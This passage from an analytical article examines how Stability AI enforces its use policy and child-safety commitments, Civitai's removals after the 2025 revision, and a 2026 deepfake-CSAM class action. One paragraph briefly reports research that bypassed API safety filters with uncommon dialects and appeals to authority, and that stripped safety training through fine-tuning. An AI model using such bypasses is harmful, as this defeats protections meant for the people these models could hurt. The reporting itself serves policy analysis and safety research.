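Stability is most specific about child abuse. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists commitments the company made alongside other AI companies and Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Stability promises to look for abusive material in prompts and outputs, let users report it, and show warnings to people who ask for child sexual abuse material. When it reports material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, it will mark files as AI-generated. It also promises an "enforcement mechanism" but does not describe it.

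None of those measures affects a self-hosted model, but others on the same list do because they take effect before release. Stability says it will remove CSAM from its training data and keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content, presumably so that a model does not learn to combine the two. Downloaded weights retain the effects of that training, at least until someone fine-tunes them on different images.

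Enforcement is unreliable even on hosted services. Stanford CRFM's Kevin Klyman cites researchers who got past the safety filters on APIs by writing prompts in uncommon dialects or by appealing to authority, and others who removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the API. He concludes that developers who keep their weights private probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases either. These developers can still close an account once they notice a violation, but Stability cannot cut off someone who runs its models on a home computer.

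Stability's list of commitments gives no figures for blocked prompts, closed accounts or reports to NCMEC. The company promised annual transparency reports starting in 2025. Thorn and its partner All Tech Is Human had recommended quarterly reports from every company, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2025). Civitai, which made the same commitments in April 2024, reports every three months. Because the reports cover child safety, even quarterly reports would not show how often Stability acts against impersonation or legal pornography.

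Other developers have also disclosed little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, compares what AI companies reveal about their models. In its 2023 edition, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them, according to Stanford CRFM. By May 2024, ten of 14 developers disclosed at least some general details of enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. The two editions covered different groups of companies, which may explain part of the improvement. These industry totals don't measure Stability's own record.

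### Would the license hold up in court?

Stability's last resort against a self-hosting user is a lawsuit, and Klyman collects several reasons to doubt that it would succeed. Licenses for open weights are copyright licenses, but it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. If it doesn't, nobody needs Stability's permission to copy the weights, and the company can enforce the license only as a contract, against people who agreed to it. That might be enough against a business that registered for the Community License. It would be much harder against someone who copied Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a friend's hard drive and never saw the license, even though using the model counts as agreement under its terms.

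Klyman also cites an argument that, under Responsible AI Licenses such as OpenRAIL, licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against downstream users, and the developer cannot sue those users itself. If a studio fine-tuned SDXL 1.0 and a customer used the result to defame a neighbor, the studio could act against the customer but would not have to, and Stability would have no claim. This objection applies less to the Community License, because every downstream user takes a license directly from Stability and, at least on paper, owes it the same duties.

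Restrictions on a model may also fail to cover software that takes in its output, or people who receive that output. If an illustrator uses a Stability model to generate a harmless portrait and a client later uses the portrait to impersonate someone, the client has never used the model and has probably not agreed to the policy.

When Klyman wrote his April 2024 post, no court had tested the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, and hardly anyone had the job of enforcing them. Suing one hobbyist over their pictures would also cost Stability far more than it could hope to recover.

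Klyman nevertheless expects the policies to have some effect. He argues that businesses will probably comply because a breach exposes them to legal risk, even if the developer might lose in court. Most other users, he adds, have no interest in making prohibited content.

His point about ordinary users is weaker than his point about businesses. If people would never have made the content, the policy did not change what they did, and Klyman himself thinks such policies are unlikely to fundamentally change how the average individual behaves. The point also fits some bans much better than others. Few people want CSAM or malware, but since July 2025 Stability has also banned legal pornography, which is in demand. Research by scholars at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere, described in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*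 (2026), found that people frequently used one of the company's later models to make not-safe-for-work images.

### Civitai's response to the 2025 revision

Civitai's actions on July 30, 2025, the day before the revised policy took effect, are good evidence for the point about businesses. The site stopped offering Stability's core models in its Generator, the tool visitors use to make images there, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the three versions of 3.5, SDXL Turbo and Stable Video Diffusion. It also withdrew 563 derivatives from the Generator, including LoRAs and "merges", which are models made by blending the weights of others.

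Civitai then removed existing images that it had rated R or higher and that users had made with these models or their derivatives, fewer than 6,000 in total. Uploaders had seven days to download their hidden images, and the site banned new ones of the same kind. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and models derived from SDXL stayed on the site, and users could still make explicit images with them.

Civitai was also under pressure from payment companies. It had already banned depictions of incest and several fetishes because of them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it lost its card processor, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. But this pressure explains the July removals poorly. Civitai treated explicit images made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 differently from those made with SDXL, and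 a payment company worried about pornography would have no reason to distinguish between them. The distinction followed Stability's licenses, so the policy very likely caused the removals.

Civitai gave up little by complying, however. It said the 563 derivatives had "seen very limited use". The site might have resisted or negotiated harder if the revision had covered SDXL.

The policy bans only certain content, but Civitai went further and removed the models from its Generator for every purpose, including landscapes. Klyman's work suggests why. A platform that offers models from many developers must either build separate enforcement systems for their different policies or apply the strictest rule on each subject to every model. If hardly anyone uses a model, dropping it is easier than doing either.

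Civitai may have done too little in another respect, because all 563 derivatives remained available for download. A user could take a LoRA designed for explicit images and run it on their own computer, where neither company would see the results. Distributing such a LoRA arguably breaches the policy's ban on facilitating prohibited content, though Civitai evidently read its duties more narrowly.

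Civitai was stricter with old images, taking them down even though users had made them while the earlier policy was in force. This is consistent with reading the Community License so that displaying an old image counts as a use under the current rules.

In its announcement, Civitai called users' "frustration and debate" understandable and said it would continue to "advocate for creative freedom". The announcement mentions no threat or demand from Stability, which may have obtained Civitai's compliance just by changing its policy page.

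### Do unenforceable bans cost a developer anything?

Open-weight developers name more prohibited uses on average than other developers. One of Klyman's explanations is that they often cannot enforce a ban against individuals, so adding another burdens them less.

Klyman's figures give this explanation little support. The two averages differ by only 4.5 categories, and the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, is about 5.3. This is based on 12 open-weight developers, with a standard deviation of 13.5, and 18 others, with a standard deviation of 15.1. There may be no real pattern to explain. Klyman also notes that many open-weight developers have no policy at all, so the average excludes them.

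A ban can hurt Stability's business even if nobody enforces it against people running the models at home. The company has one policy for all its technology, so any rule it adds for downloaders also applies to paying API customers, against whom it can enforce the rule. Klyman points out that restrictions can also put off cautious businesses, whose lawyers may recommend a model without them. And because of the 2025 ban, Stability lost its place in Civitai's Generator, even for images that the policy allows. Klyman's explanation would fit better if Stability only published weights and sold no services.

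### Criticism of strict enforcement

Some critics object to the likely effects of strict enforcement. Klyman warns that it may require developers to watch users closely, which could lead to privacy violations. It could also make models refuse more harmless requests.

The policy could also deter safety research. Earlier research examined seven major developers and found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. Stability AI's 2025 policy covers research, so testing whether a model's safeguards can withstand an attack would seem to break the clause against bypassing them, even if the purpose is to report the weakness.

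Klyman argues that a broad ban on sexual content would bar sex workers from using a model to make intimate images of themselves, so non-consensual images might come to dominate the market for their likenesses. He wrote this before Stability's 2025 revision, but it applies directly to a ban that makes no exception for consent. The effect would be worst with open weights, because people who make non-consensual images can ignore the policy at home, while a sex worker who sells through a platform has to follow it.

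Klyman also questions who makes the rules. Developers write them without input from users and, in his view, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. As evidence, he notes that 26 of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation, while only 21 explicitly prohibited child abuse material. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general. That ban covers child abuse material nearly everywhere but not most misinformation, so developers had more reason to name misinformation separately.

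He complains more broadly that acceptable use policies shift responsibility from the company that built a model to its users, some of whom are badly placed to bear it. He gives the example of self-harm, where holding users responsible makes sense for someone who spreads such content maliciously, but much less for a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.

### The class action

A lawsuit in federal court in California now raises the question of the developer's own responsibility. Three plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed the original *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on March 16 against Elon Musk's company xAI alone. They allege that a perpetrator used AI to turn real photographs of them into CSAM. In July, an amended complaint added two plaintiffs and made Stability AI a defendant. The claims against Stability come from the original three, who live in Tennessee. According to Michigan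 Public, the complaint says that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

According to Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms, the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs someone turned into sexually explicit content with an app built on Stability's models. They are suing under state law, Masha's Law and the federal trafficking statute, with claims that include negligence and defective product design. They seek damages and a court order, and want the companies to install better safeguards.

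The plaintiffs suing Stability make two main allegations. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the first, that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights although it knew the training data contained CSAM. The second is that version 2.0 had stronger protections, which Stability removed from later models because users disliked them. The plaintiffs say this led to a spread of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images.

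Independent evidence supports parts of this account. CyberScoop cites a 2023 Stanford study that found CSAM in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. But the license for the 1.x models dates from August 2022, so a study published the next year cannot by itself show what Stability knew when the first model came out. The company may also dispute that it released the model, since the license's copyright notice does not name Stability.

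On the second allegation, Michigan Public reports that Stability said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2. The study by the Wisconsin and MIT scholars found that this version was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later model produced a higher proportion of not-safe-for-work content. These findings are consistent with a retreat from the stricter design, but they do not establish the motive, and most not-safe-for-work content is not CSAM.

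Stability told NPR that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety is not a top priority. It said it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked regularly with civil society groups to strengthen them. It did not respond to CyberScoop. In July 2026 the case was still at the pleading stage, so the claims about what Stability knew and why it changed its models remained allegations.

The policy forbids what the perpetrator is accused of, but that may be a weak defense for Stability. Design claims generally concern the product as released, including whether its maker could have foreseen the misuse and could reasonably have prevented it, and a rule for users does not change the model's weights. An agreement between Stability and its users also cannot take away the rights of the plaintiffs, who never agreed to it. If the app ran on a 1.x model or SDXL 1.0, the policy probably did not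 apply to it.

Plaintiffs could even use the policy against the company, because a ban on CSAM suggests Stability expected some people to try to make it. Stability could answer that the ban shows it took some care, and that the perpetrator and the app's developer are to blame for ignoring it. That answer would be more persuasive if the company could show it had enforced the ban, for example by ending the licenses of developers who built nudify apps on its models.
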